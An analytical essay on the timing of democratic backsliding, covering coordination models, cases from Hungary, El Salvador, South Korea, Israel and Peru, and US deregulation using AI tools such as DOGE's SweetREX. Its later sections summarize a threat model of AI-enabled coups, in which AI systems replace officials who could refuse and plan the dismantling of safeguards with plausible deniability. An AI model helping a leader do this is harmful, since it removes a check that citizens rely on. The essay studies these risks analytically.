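If the government cancels an election, all 1,000 people notice, and each knows that the others have noticed too, so they can expect enough others to join them if they act. If the government appoints a biased judge, perhaps 500 people see an abuse and the rest see ordinary politics. Those 500 are too few to succeed, so none of them acts. Even 700 people who saw an abuse would stay at home if each believed that only 500 had seen it. Removing a judge mid-term is riskier for the government than appointing a biased one, because anyone can look up when the term was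 due to end.

Citizens may not resist even after a canceled election. If everyone expects everyone else to stay at home, they all will. Some may also be tempted to let others take the risk, since 600 people are enough. Fearon's answer is that citizens have a shared reputation to protect. If they fail to respond once, nobody will expect them to respond again, and the ruler can do as he likes.

Let x be what a citizen gains in each period from a ruler who keeps to the rules, c the cost of protesting, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to the next period compared with this one. Protesting to preserve the arrangement is worthwhile if

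δx/(1 − δ) ≥ c.

If δ is 0.9, a citizen will bear a cost of up to nine times x. The ruler similarly compares taking everything now with keeping a smaller share for as long as he stays in office. He keeps to the rules only if the citizens' total share is no more than δ, here 90 percent. If δ falls to 0.5, citizens will bear a cost of only x, and the ruler will leave them no more than half. By the same reasoning, the threat of removal does less to deter an incumbent who already expects to lose office soon.

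Fixed election dates matter in Fearon's model because citizens otherwise know too little about one another. In a large country, people know how the government has treated them but not how it has treated everyone else, and small protests go unnoticed. Under these conditions, the only peaceful outcome in the model without elections is that the ruler gives citizens nothing. A known election date gives everyone the same signal, because they can all see whether the vote takes place. If it does, the result also shows how many people are dissatisfied.

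Fearon points out a weakness in his own model. An elected ruler can undermine democracy in steps "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for." Buying a television station or padding the vote in a few districts does not change the election date, so citizens again have to guess what others think. Election monitors can help by giving everyone the same account of what happened, as they did in Ukraine in 2004, when their reports prompted mass protests.

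The record of elected incumbents partly fits this argument. Most have held national elections on schedule. When they bypassed other rules, they often left room to argue about whether they had broken them, as Bukele did with the ruling that allowed his re-election and Zimbabwe's majority did with the word "notwithstanding". The removal of El Salvador's constitutional judges fits less well, because the assembly did it openly and in a single day. Bukele's popularity probably mattered more there than any doubt about the law.

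### How ambiguous steps weaken later resistance

In *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, Ingham (2025) argues that actions of doubtful legitimacy do lasting damage even if they break no rule. When citizens disagree about such an action, some accept it because they sincerely think it lawful, and others because it helps their party. Opponents can't easily tell these two groups apart and may conclude that few of the people who accept the action care about the rules. Those people may suspect the same of anyone who protests.

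One of Ingham's examples is the US Senate's refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Barack Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. No written rule required hearings, and it was arguable whether an unwritten rule still did. Ingham suggests that the refusal, legitimate or not, left many people with less faith in their fellow citizens' commitment to fair play.

In the imaginary republic, a series of such disputes might convince each of the 1,000 defenders that only 500 of the others would ever act. Nobody would then resist a canceled election, even though all 1,000 would recognize it and still want to stop it. Ambiguous steps can therefore make a later seizure of power easier without changing anyone's values. Ingham does not test this theory with data, so the strength of the effect is unknown.

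The theory also raises a problem for governments trying to repair a democracy. Restraint preserves trust but may leave other damage in place, which Ingham calls the "Democrat's Dilemma". Péter Magyar's government faced this choice in Hungary in 2026. Ending judges' terms early removed some of Fidesz's appointees, but even critics of Fidesz disagreed about whether this was legitimate.

### Slowness as a strategy

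The coordination argument treats dates as a constraint on incumbents, while Haggard and Kaufman see a slow pace as more of an advantage for incumbents. They give two reasons why small steps work. First, courts, civil rights and fair elections protect one another, so weakening one makes the next easier to attack. Second, people judge each new step against what they have become used to, so an abuse that would have shocked them five years earlier may seem minor.

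Only the second reason gives an incumbent a motive to go slowly. If only the first mattered, an incumbent would take each step as soon as the previous one made it possible.

Formal models show other ways in which small steps can succeed. In one by William Howell, Kenneth Shepsle and Stephane Wolton, which Grillo and colleagues review, an executive asks for more authority and another institution, such as a legislature, decides whether to object. The legislature would disagree with the executive's policies in normal times but agree with them in an emergency, and it must decide before it knows which is coming. It therefore accepts some increase in authority in case it turns out to be useful. After that, objecting to a further request only returns policy to the limit already granted, not to the starting point. The executive can then ask for more, and authority grows step by step even though everyone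 in the model understands what is happening.

In a model by Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato, voters compare what a government does with what they expected it to do. When an incumbent attacks a democratic rule, voters fear an extreme policy, and if he then chooses a milder one, their relief increases his support. An incumbent with fairly moderate aims may therefore attack the rules in order to back down afterward. The tactic depends on alarming voters, so stronger democratic values can encourage it. An incumbent using it would gain new powers and leave some unused.

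In other models, erosion can be slow even when the incumbent shows no restraint. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, define backsliding as a process in which the government takes "every opportunity" to make itself harder to remove. In their model, each opportunity adds an unpredictable amount to the incumbent's electoral advantage, so an incumbent who takes them all may still need several periods to become secure. Backsliding may happen because voters like the incumbent and allow it, or because the incumbent is unpopular and has no other way to stay in office.

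Opponents can also slow an incumbent down. *A Long Battle* (Somer, 2025) describes Turkey since 2002 as a case of trench warfare, in which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan fought state institutions, civil society and at times his own party. Erdoğan mainly used parliament to change the laws, but he advanced through a series of political crises. On this account, he spent much of the time overcoming resistance, rather than waiting for a date or deliberately delaying.

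Small steps can still influence how opponents fight back. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, by Matthew Cleary and Aykut Öztürk, finds that uncertainty about an incumbent's intentions tends to make the opposition cautious at first, but that its reasons for moderation weaken over time. Aggressive opposition tactics made matters worse in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, while moderation helped sustain democratic institutions in Ecuador and, for some years, in Bolivia.

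An aggressive response can help the incumbent, as it did in Venezuela. In 2002, opposition leaders and senior officers briefly detained Hugo Chávez, and the civilian leader of the coup announced that he would dissolve the legislature and scrap the constitution. Haggard and Kaufman observe that this let Chávez present himself as the defender of democracy. He returned to power and purged the military.

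### What the timing of steps can show

If calendars delay incumbents, the steps they take to erode democracy should cluster just after the dates when those steps become possible. If incumbents choose to go slowly, they should leave many permitted steps untaken. The cases described earlier include both patterns.

| Step | Gap between the date it became possible and the step |
|---|---|
| El Salvador's new assembly replaces the constitutional judges, 2021 | Same day |
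| An ally takes over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, 2016 | 2 days |
| Zimbabwe's government tables its amendment after the notice period, 2026 | 16 days |
| El Salvador's assembly ratifies a new amendment procedure, 2025 | 9 months |
| Fidesz introduces a new Hungarian constitution, 2011 | About 10 months |
| Zimbabwe's government publishes the amendment after its party's resolution, 2026 | Almost 16 months |

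The two shortest gaps came when an incumbent was waiting to gain control of an institution that could block its plans. The longer gaps came when the incumbent already had the votes and faced no early deadline. Calendars may therefore matter most before an incumbent controls the main institutions, and political choice may matter more afterward. But these cases are well documented, not a representative sample. Deliberate slowness also explains only part of the longer gaps, since Fidesz had a constitution to write and Zimbabwe's ruling party was divided over the succession.

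In Venezuela, Chávez's allies had controlled the legislature for years when they enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. Haggard and Kaufman place this shortly after he won the 2004 recall referendum. The new seats did not depend on any judge's term ending, so his victory explains the timing better than the judicial calendar does. By Haggard and Kaufman's measure, Venezuelan democracy had been eroding for eight years before the country stopped being an electoral democracy.

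If fixed dates determined the order in which institutions decline, that order should vary between countries, because judges' terms and legislative calendars do. *How Autocratization Unfolds* instead reports a general tendency for courts and legislatures to weaken first and elections last. That pattern makes more sense if incumbents attack courts early because independent judges could block everything else. However, V-Dem's finding that free expression often declines first fits the calendar explanation, because no fixed date protects the press.

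Haggard and Kaufman list the year in which each country's scores for court independence, civil society, media freedom and the election authority were lowest. The court score reached its low first in Venezuela, Bolivia and the Dominican Republic, but in North Macedonia the media score reached its low in 2012, four years before the court score did. These figures record when decline was deepest rather than when it began, and they stop in 2019, so they do not show which institution an incumbent attacked first.

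### Sudden attempts in South Korea, Israel and Peru

A leader who tries to move fast can provoke effective resistance if the breach is obvious. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Soldiers entered the assembly building but did not force the legislators out. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, met and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The assembly impeached him eleven days after the declaration, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

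The breach was easy to recognize, as the coordination argument requires. Opponents also knew exactly what to do, because South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly asks for it. Legislators had to reach the chamber and vote in the middle of the night, but they did not have to agree on a strategy first. Yoon was also unpopular, with an approval rating of about 20 percent.

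Israel's government tried to change the judiciary quickly through ordinary legislation. In January 2023, six days after Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition took office, its justice minister announced a plan to give the coalition control over judicial appointments and let a simple majority of parliament override the Supreme Court. The coalition had 64 of the 120 seats and did not have to wait for any date set by law. Hundreds of thousands of people joined protests, and many military reservists threatened to stop volunteering for duty. On 26 March Netanyahu dismissed the defense minister, who had called for a pause. A general strike began the next day, and Netanyahu suspended the plan that evening.

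Israelis coordinated against the bills even though the bills followed parliamentary procedure and supporters defended them as democratic reform. The announcement probably helped opponents, because it presented several changes as one package and gave them a single target. This supports Haggard and Kaufman's view that separate steps are harder to resist.

Later events only partly support that view. In July 2023 the coalition passed one piece of the plan, a law that stopped courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. In March 2025 parliament changed how the country selects judges, but delayed the change until after the next election. Splitting up the package got that law through, but passing it took two more years.

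Even an obvious breach can succeed, as it did in Peru. On 5 April 1992, with tanks on the streets, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress, suspended much of the constitution and began purging the courts. The army supported him, and about 80 percent of poll respondents approved of the closure. Peru had recently suffered hyperinflation and was fighting the Shining Path insurgency, and many Peruvians blamed Congress and the courts for failing to deal with either.

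This result is consistent with the coordination argument. A clear breach helps people who want to resist find one another, but in Peru there were too few of them. Publicity may even have helped Fujimori, because his opponents could see how isolated they were.

Thirty years later, Peru's President Pedro Castillo tried much the same thing and failed. On 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, he announced that he was dissolving it. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police refused to support him. Congress met and removed him that afternoon, and his police escort took him into custody. His approval rating was about 30 percent. Public support and military backing went together in both Peruvian cases, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

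The calendar may help explain why Yoon, Fujimori and Castillo broke the rules, since an incumbent has much less reason to respect a timetable if the date they need will come too late. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, distinguish the capture of a legislature from power grabs by the executive and from the use of popular votes to override other institutions. All three presidents faced hostile legislatures that were due to last at least as long as their own terms, and none could run for immediate re-election, so waiting would never have given them a friendly legislature. Bukele also had to wait for one, but he got it with three years of his first term left.

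These cases don't allow a fair comparison of how often sudden power grabs and gradual erosion succeed. Two of the three power grabs collapsed within hours, but leaders who attempt one are often already weak. Somer and McCoy (2026) found that of 25 countries where democracy has eroded since 1990, only four recovered their original quality of democracy, and three of those recoveries were still less than five years old. But a list of countries where democracy eroded leaves out gradual attempts that failed early.

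### Allied officials and foreign pressure

An incumbent who breaks a timetable needs soldiers to clear a building, clerks to stop preparing an election, and judges to accept the result. Officials can often coordinate more easily than the public because they are fewer and know one another. In Fearon's model, a small group that can remove a ruler can also demand a larger share of the benefits. An incumbent therefore has reason to fear a few senior officers or party leaders more than a large but scattered opposition.

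In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) explains why leaders accept some dependence on their allies. Supporters take risks in return for later rewards, which the leader is tempted to withhold once he has won. A leader whom nobody can judge can therefore recruit only limited support. He can attract more by gathering his supporters in a council or court that could bring him down if he cheated one of them.

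Myerson's model is about leaders fighting to establish a regime, but it may also help explain why elected incumbents keep some timetables. Under fixed terms and regular nominations, ambitious allies know when their own turn may come. A president who extends his term takes that chance away from them, which may be why the ruling parties in Zambia and Nigeria turned against their presidents' plans for a third term. An incumbent is less likely to lose allies by changing a date that protects only opponents, such as a hostile judge's retirement date.

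Foreign governments usually act too slowly to affect the first few hours of a power grab. South Korea's martial law ended before they could do much about it. They can have more influence afterward if the country depends on them for money or trade. The EU court's interim order helped Polish judges keep their posts because it arrived within months. Hungary's reliance on foreign investment may have discouraged Fidesz from canceling or openly stealing the 2026 election.

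In Peru, foreign pressure restored an election timetable without undoing the breach. The United States suspended aid, and the Organization of American States demanded a return to democracy. In May 1992 Fujimori promised to hold elections for a new congress that would also write a constitution. Peruvians voted that November, and his allies won a majority. The new constitution, which voters narrowly approved in 1993, allowed a president to serve two terms in a row. Fujimori was reelected on schedule in 1995.

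## The labor of erosion and what AI could save

AI can speed up erosion only where labor causes the delay. That labor includes drafting laws and orders, searching the law for openings, vetting and replacing staff, investigating opponents, litigating and producing propaganda.

### Where labor has been scarce

Drafting has been a bottleneck mainly when there was a lot of legal text to write. The news organization ProPublica reports that writing or revising a complex federal regulation in the United States takes months and sometimes years. In Hungary, Fidesz had to amend at least a quarter of the laws it passed in 2011 within a year, which suggests that its drafters could not keep up. But the texts that mattered most were often short. In El Salvador, amending a few clauses was enough to let Nayib Bukele run for office indefinitely, and the change was not delayed by a shortage of drafters.

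Searching for legal openings takes a lot of reading. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered eleven federal agencies to add expiry dates to potentially all their rules under certain laws, and gave them less than six months. A year into his term, only two had issued rules in response, both late, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook*. A shortage of staff to read the rules may explain some of this, but one of the two, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed its rules and decided to keep most of them.

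Vetting candidates for a few top posts has seldom slowed democratic erosion. Poland's PiS had a new president of the Constitutional Tribunal in place two days after the old one's term ended. Filling thousands of ordinary posts is harder. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. The administration created much of this shortage itself by deliberately cutting the federal workforce.

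Investigations of prominent opponents have been limited more by a shortage of willing officials than by the hours of work required. The Justice Department has brought several cases against Trump's adversaries since he publicly called for them, according to Tangle's *Following up on Project 2025*. William Pulte, who runs the housing finance regulator, made criminal referrals against a senator, a state attorney general and the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, according to the *Demanding accountability report* by Democracy Forward, a legal group that is suing his agency. Such referrals take little labor, but to get James Comey charged, the administration had to install a new prosecutor, who then obtained the indictment in three days.

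No government can hire enough people to read everything its ordinary critics post, so monitoring them is probably the task where AI adds most to what a government could do before. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* cites media reports that the administration has used AI to monitor immigrants and revoke their visas over things they said.

The evidence on litigation and propaganda is thinner. More than 600 lawsuits must have strained the Trump administration's lawyers, but how long the cases took depended more on courts' schedules than on lawyers' hours. In Hungary, Fidesz had plenty of people to write its messages but needed control of media outlets, and in 2018 friendly owners handed more than 400 of them to a single foundation.

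### Project 2025 and work done in advance

Much of the labor can take place before a leader wins office. The Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, organized Project 2025 as a plan for the next conservative president. It published the project's book of proposals in April 2023, 21 months before Trump's second inauguration, and built a database of possible appointees. Trump disavowed the plan during the campaign but then carried out many of its recommendations, largely through directives and executive orders, according to *Trump, Project 2025 and the dismantling of the administrative state* (2025).

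Estimates of how much he carried out depend on what counts as done. Center for Progressive Reform's *One Year of Project 2025* found that the administration had begun or completed 283 of 532 recommended domestic actions within twelve months, or 53 percent. Heritage claimed the same percentage in a June 2026 fundraising email, according to Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026). Another tracker showed 47 percent, but only 116 of the tracker's 317 objectives, or 37 percent, were complete, according to Blavity's *Project 2025 has achieved almost half its goals according to tracker website*. The 47 percent figure would make sense if the tracker gave half credit for the 63 objectives still in progress.

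Heritage and its critics both had reasons to prefer a high number. Many of the proposals are also ordinary conservative policy, so these counts measure how fast a government followed a plan rather than how far it eroded democracy.

The plan was written while Trump was out of office and could not yet carry it out, so faster drafting would not have brought his program forward. AI would help a winner who had not prepared. An American president-elect has about eleven weeks before taking office, which is too short for people to write a plan on this scale but may be long enough with AI. A newcomer with a young party, as Bukele was in 2019, would therefore gain more than a candidate backed by a large think tank.

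AI cannot supply trusted people as easily. Tangle's list of senior officials with links to the project includes John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, and Tom Homan, who oversees border policy. Software can screen thousands of applications for such jobs, but a president still has to decide whom to trust.

### American rulemaking as a test case

The best-documented attempt to save this kind of labor with AI concerns US federal regulations, the binding rules that agencies write to carry out laws. Most deregulation does not erode democracy, but the procedure used for it also covers rules on civil rights and immigration, and it involves labor, a calendar and a bypass.

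Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency makes or repeals a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments, considering them, and publishing a final rule that responds to the significant ones (Hart-Curran and Kranz, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, 2026). The process usually takes at least a year, according to GovExec's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026).

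Only a small part of that year is waiting time, and most of the rest is labor. The law sets no general minimum for the comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. A final rule normally has to wait another 30 days before taking effect. The White House also reviews important rules. In October 2025 it limited its reviews of deregulatory rules to 14 or 28 days, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025).

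An agency can skip the comments if it finds "good cause" to think them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It may then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterward. With invented but plausible times, the repeal of one rule might look like this:

| Stage | Ordinary process (months) | With labor ten times faster | Interim final rule | Interim final rule with faster labor |
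|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| White House review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public comments | 2 | 2 | None | None |
| Answer comments and write the final rule | 3 | 0.3 | None | None |
| Second White House review | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| Delay before taking effect | 1 | 1 | None | None |
| Total | 13 | 5.8 | 6 | 1.5 |

AI alone saves about as much time here as the bypass alone, because labor makes up eight of the 13 months. In a court takeover, by contrast, most of the time is spent waiting for vacancies. With both AI and the bypass, the agency finishes in six weeks. It can also run the process for many rules at once, which matters more to a president with thousands of rules to repeal.

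### What the tools were supposed to save

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on an AI tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk. DOGE planned to analyze about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing rules in under two weeks. According to The Daily Beast's *DOGE goons use AI to delete hundreds of federal regulations*, DOGE claimed in a presentation that AI would cut the hours people spend on deregulation by 93 percent.

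Documents released later describe what is apparently the same tool, called SweetREX. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that it would recommend whether the housing department should keep, delete or partly delete each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. DOGE estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 public comments would take 2.4 hours instead of 36. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted quickly. If so, DOGE did not know the process well, but may also have understated how much time AI could save.

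The instructions made deletion the default. Staff who disagreed with the tool had to justify themselves in writing, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Normally, someone who wants to repeal a rule has to build the case, but here that work fell to whoever wanted to keep it. An incumbent could use the same method against other checks, for example by having software recommend which officials to dismiss and requiring managers to defend each one they kept.

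The Department of Transportation went further and planned to have Google's Gemini model write the rules. ProPublica reports that the presenter at a December 2025 demonstration said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, which would make drafting five to ten times faster. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. The sample produced at the demonstration appeared to lack the text of the regulation.

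These savings are forecasts by people promoting the tools, not measurements. But AI can clearly draft regulations. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) quotes an abstract in which the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies are already using AI to write regulations and that the text can pass undetected. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In August 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using AI to analyze public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. So by late 2026, AI could do part of the work at every stage that consists mainly of reading and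 writing.

### How agencies got round the comment period

From early 2025, the White House also told agencies to bypass the calendar by repealing, without public comment, rules they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had skipped comment on these grounds by June 2026. When a court declares an entire rule unlawful, the agency may have no choice but to withdraw it. But an agency that has only changed its own reading of the law usually still has options, and the public can comment on those.

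Agencies used other exceptions more often. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim rule that immediately gave oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane emissions. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the agency had no good cause to skip public comments. In December the agency replaced the interim rule with a final one, and the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether skipping comments had been lawful.

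Part of the calendar was voluntary. Since 1971 the health department had invited comments on rules about grants and benefits, though the law did not require it. It dropped that policy in March 2025 by publishing a short notice.

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majority, but only within a limited period, which for the Biden administration's last rules ended in spring 2025. In January 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a 2023 land order that restricted mining in Minnesota, and GovExec reports that both chambers then voted to revoke it. On this reading, the period starts only when Congress receives the document, so Congress may be able to revoke any old decision that an agency never sent. With AI, compiling a list of such decisions takes little labor.

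It is hard to say how much more often agencies now skip public comment. *Access Denied* (Minovi 2025) found that six science agencies skipped it for 182 of roughly 600 final rules, or about 30 percent, in the first six months of Trump's second administration. Just Security describes skipping comment as the exception and says that agencies took comments on many of the most significant repeals. Both can be right, because Minovi's figure includes minor rules. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, gives a baseline: outside the pandemic, agencies issued two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal. Its data stop on the day Trump returned to office and leave out minor rules, so they cannot show whether Minovi's 30 percent is unusual.

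### Why so few rules changed

The results fell far short of DOGE's goal of cutting regulations by half. McLaughlin (2026), in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, found that the Code of Federal Regulations had shrunk by 0.57 percent in words and by 0.87 percent in restrictions, meaning terms such as "shall" and "must". DOGE counted regulations rather than words, but the difference in units cannot explain so large a gap. FedScoop's source could not tell whether the tool had led the housing department to change any rules.

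The White House reported 646 deregulatory actions in eight months, but only 218 affected the code. Bloustein School's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* cites a Bloomberg Law count of at least 17 economically significant deregulatory actions by mid-March 2026.

The comment process explains some of the shortfall. A repeal that began with the tool in July 2025 would ordinarily finish in the second half of 2026 at the earliest, so more repeals may follow. Agencies also had their own reasons to go slowly. Some disagreed with the orders, and others may have wanted their repeals to survive in court, where a judge can cancel a rule if the agency's reasoning ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the evidence.

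AI makes this legal risk worse if nobody checks its work. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency may have to independently confirm the reasoning in an AI-written rule, which could take as much human effort as writing an ordinary rule. Courts have not yet tested that argument. Much of the concern rests on the errors of models from 2025, and newer models are considerably better. If they make fewer mistakes, checking will take less time, although officials are still legally expected to make the decision.

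### Three effects of cheaper labor

Working faster, making bypasses easier and preparing many steps at once can all change the pace of erosion, but they do not depend on the calendar in the same way.

Amdahl's law implies that faster work saves the least time when fixed calendars determine how long a process takes. AI could speed up American rulemaking considerably because the fixed waits are short. A government waiting five years for vacancies on a court would gain little time from faster work.

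If a calendar cannot be bypassed, making bypasses easier has no effect. Few calendars are that strong, so AI's effect depends on what made the bypass hard. AI reduces the work of finding an overlooked deadline, writing a plausible justification or defending it in court, but it does little when the obstacle is a lack of votes. Fidesz's amendment on migrants failed by two votes in 2016, and better drafting would not have won them.

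Even if every date stays fixed, a government can do more at each opening by preparing more steps in advance. Suppose the government of the imaginary republic has to wait 36 months for a friendly court, and its lawyers need three months to prepare each bill. It will have 12 bills ready when the court changes hands. If the lawyers work ten times faster, it will have 120. Parliament could have time to pass them all, since Hungary's parliament adopted more than 200 laws a year between 2010 and 2014.

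The larger number of bills is also harder for opponents to challenge. If they can get 20 cases before the courts in the first year, they can challenge all 12 bills but only a sixth of the 120. Zerzan seems to have had something similar in mind at the transport department. He told colleagues that rules need only be "good enough" and that "we're flooding the zone", according to ProPublica's account of the meeting notes. Fixed dates may even help such a government, because it knows when to have everything ready.

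### Could AI replace cooperative officials?

The discussion so far has treated AI only as cheap labor. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that more advanced systems could also remove some of the reasons incumbents respect limits at all. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and public administration. They note that many researchers and industry leaders consider this plausible within five or ten years.

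A state often lacks the staff to enforce its laws fully, so an incumbent with cheap AI labor could enforce them selectively against opponents. Tax audits and building inspections, for example, need no new law or vote. No calendar protects against this, because the government already has the legal power and lacked only the labor to use it.

A leader with exclusive access to such AI could also use it to find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards and plan how to dismantle them while keeping what the report calls "plausible deniability". Incumbents who go slowly often do so to avoid an obvious breach. If AI could find steps that achieve more but look just as harmless, or accurately predict which steps would cause protests, an incumbent could move faster without more risk because of better judgment about resistance rather than less labor.

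Even dictators depend on officials to carry out orders, and those officials can refuse, delay or tell the press. A prosecutor might doubt a case, for example, or a clerk might keep preparing a canceled election. If a leader replaced such officials with AI systems that obeyed only him, that check would disappear. According to the report, this would be especially worrying in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

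However, an incumbent still needs some things that no software can provide, such as legislators' votes and judges' rulings. Replacing officials with AI also takes contracts, money and often new legislation, so the attempt would be constrained by institutional calendars and would attract attention. The report expects close scrutiny of AI in government, but warns that a war or other emergency could weaken that scrutiny. It also describes how a leader might use AI to win landslide elections, which would secure the legislators' votes. Fidesz's defeat in 2026, after years of dominating the media, is a reason to doubt that this would work, although its campaigns did not have the kind of AI the report describes.

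Rules for AI systems might help, but erosion is a difficult case for them. The report recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to serve partisan interests. A system that followed the law would presumably not help cancel an election, but it might well help lower judges' retirement age, because most steps in erosion are lawful on their own. According to the report, it is unclear what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, a situation that incumbents such as Emmerson Mnangagwa have deliberately created.

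### Can courts and opponents keep up?

The Forethought argument depends heavily on exclusive access to AI. Forethought concedes that if everyone had the same AI, different actors could keep each other in check. At present, governments and their opponents can buy much the same models. Ascher urges lawyers to search the transport department's new rules for errors, and AI can help with that. It can also help opponents write detailed comments, which can create more work for an agency because it has to answer the significant ones.

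Opponents still have two disadvantages. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, so, as Dooling points out, nobody knows which ones to challenge on that ground. Courts also have their own calendars. Judges must give both sides time to file arguments and respond, and they hear cases one after another. AI can speed up a judge's research, but a fair hearing takes time by design. A government that has bypassed its own waiting period can therefore act at once while its challengers must wait, as the environmental groups did in the methane case. Interim orders reduce this disadvantage, which is why they mattered so much for judges in Poland.

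Moving faster may also provoke resistance sooner. Israel's government united its opponents in 2023 by announcing its judicial changes as one package, and a government that published 120 bills in a day could unite its opponents too. An incumbent who feared this would release the bills slowly and lose much of the time AI had saved. In the United States, however, Trump's rapid start in 2025 brought hundreds of lawsuits but little resistance from Congress, where his own party had the majority.

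### When AI changes faster than governments

A fixed election date can also come too late. DOGE's deregulation tool became public six months into Trump's second term. The transport department's plan followed six months later, and by the twentieth month Dooling was describing AI-written regulations as "no longer hypothetical". All of this happened before voters could respond in a national election.

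Suppose the amount of legal work a government can get from a fixed budget doubles every year. It would grow 16-fold over a four-year presidential term and about 500-fold over a judge's nine-year term. Voters would choose a president without knowing what the president's staff could do by the end of the term. Long terms were meant to keep officials independent of short-term politics, but they also leave more time for conditions to change after officials are chosen.

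Forethought's forecast, if right, could make the timing worse. Five years from its publication is April 2030, during the next American presidential term. Voters would have chosen that president in November 2028, before the technology arrived, and could not choose another until November 2032. They could elect a new Congress in November 2030, but it could not meet until January 2031.

Recent deregulation suggests that governments will take longer to use AI than companies take to improve it. DOGE had a tool that could sort a thousand rules in two weeks, but less than 1 percent of the regulatory code disappeared. Lawyers, reluctant staff and courts used up the time the tool had saved. These delays depend on people, so they would shrink if AI replaced those people.

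Checks that opponents can use on any day are better suited to fast change than checks tied to a date. In 2024, South Korea's legislators ended martial law within hours because the constitution let them vote as soon as they could reach the chamber. If they had needed to wait for the next session or election, the number who objected would hardly have mattered.
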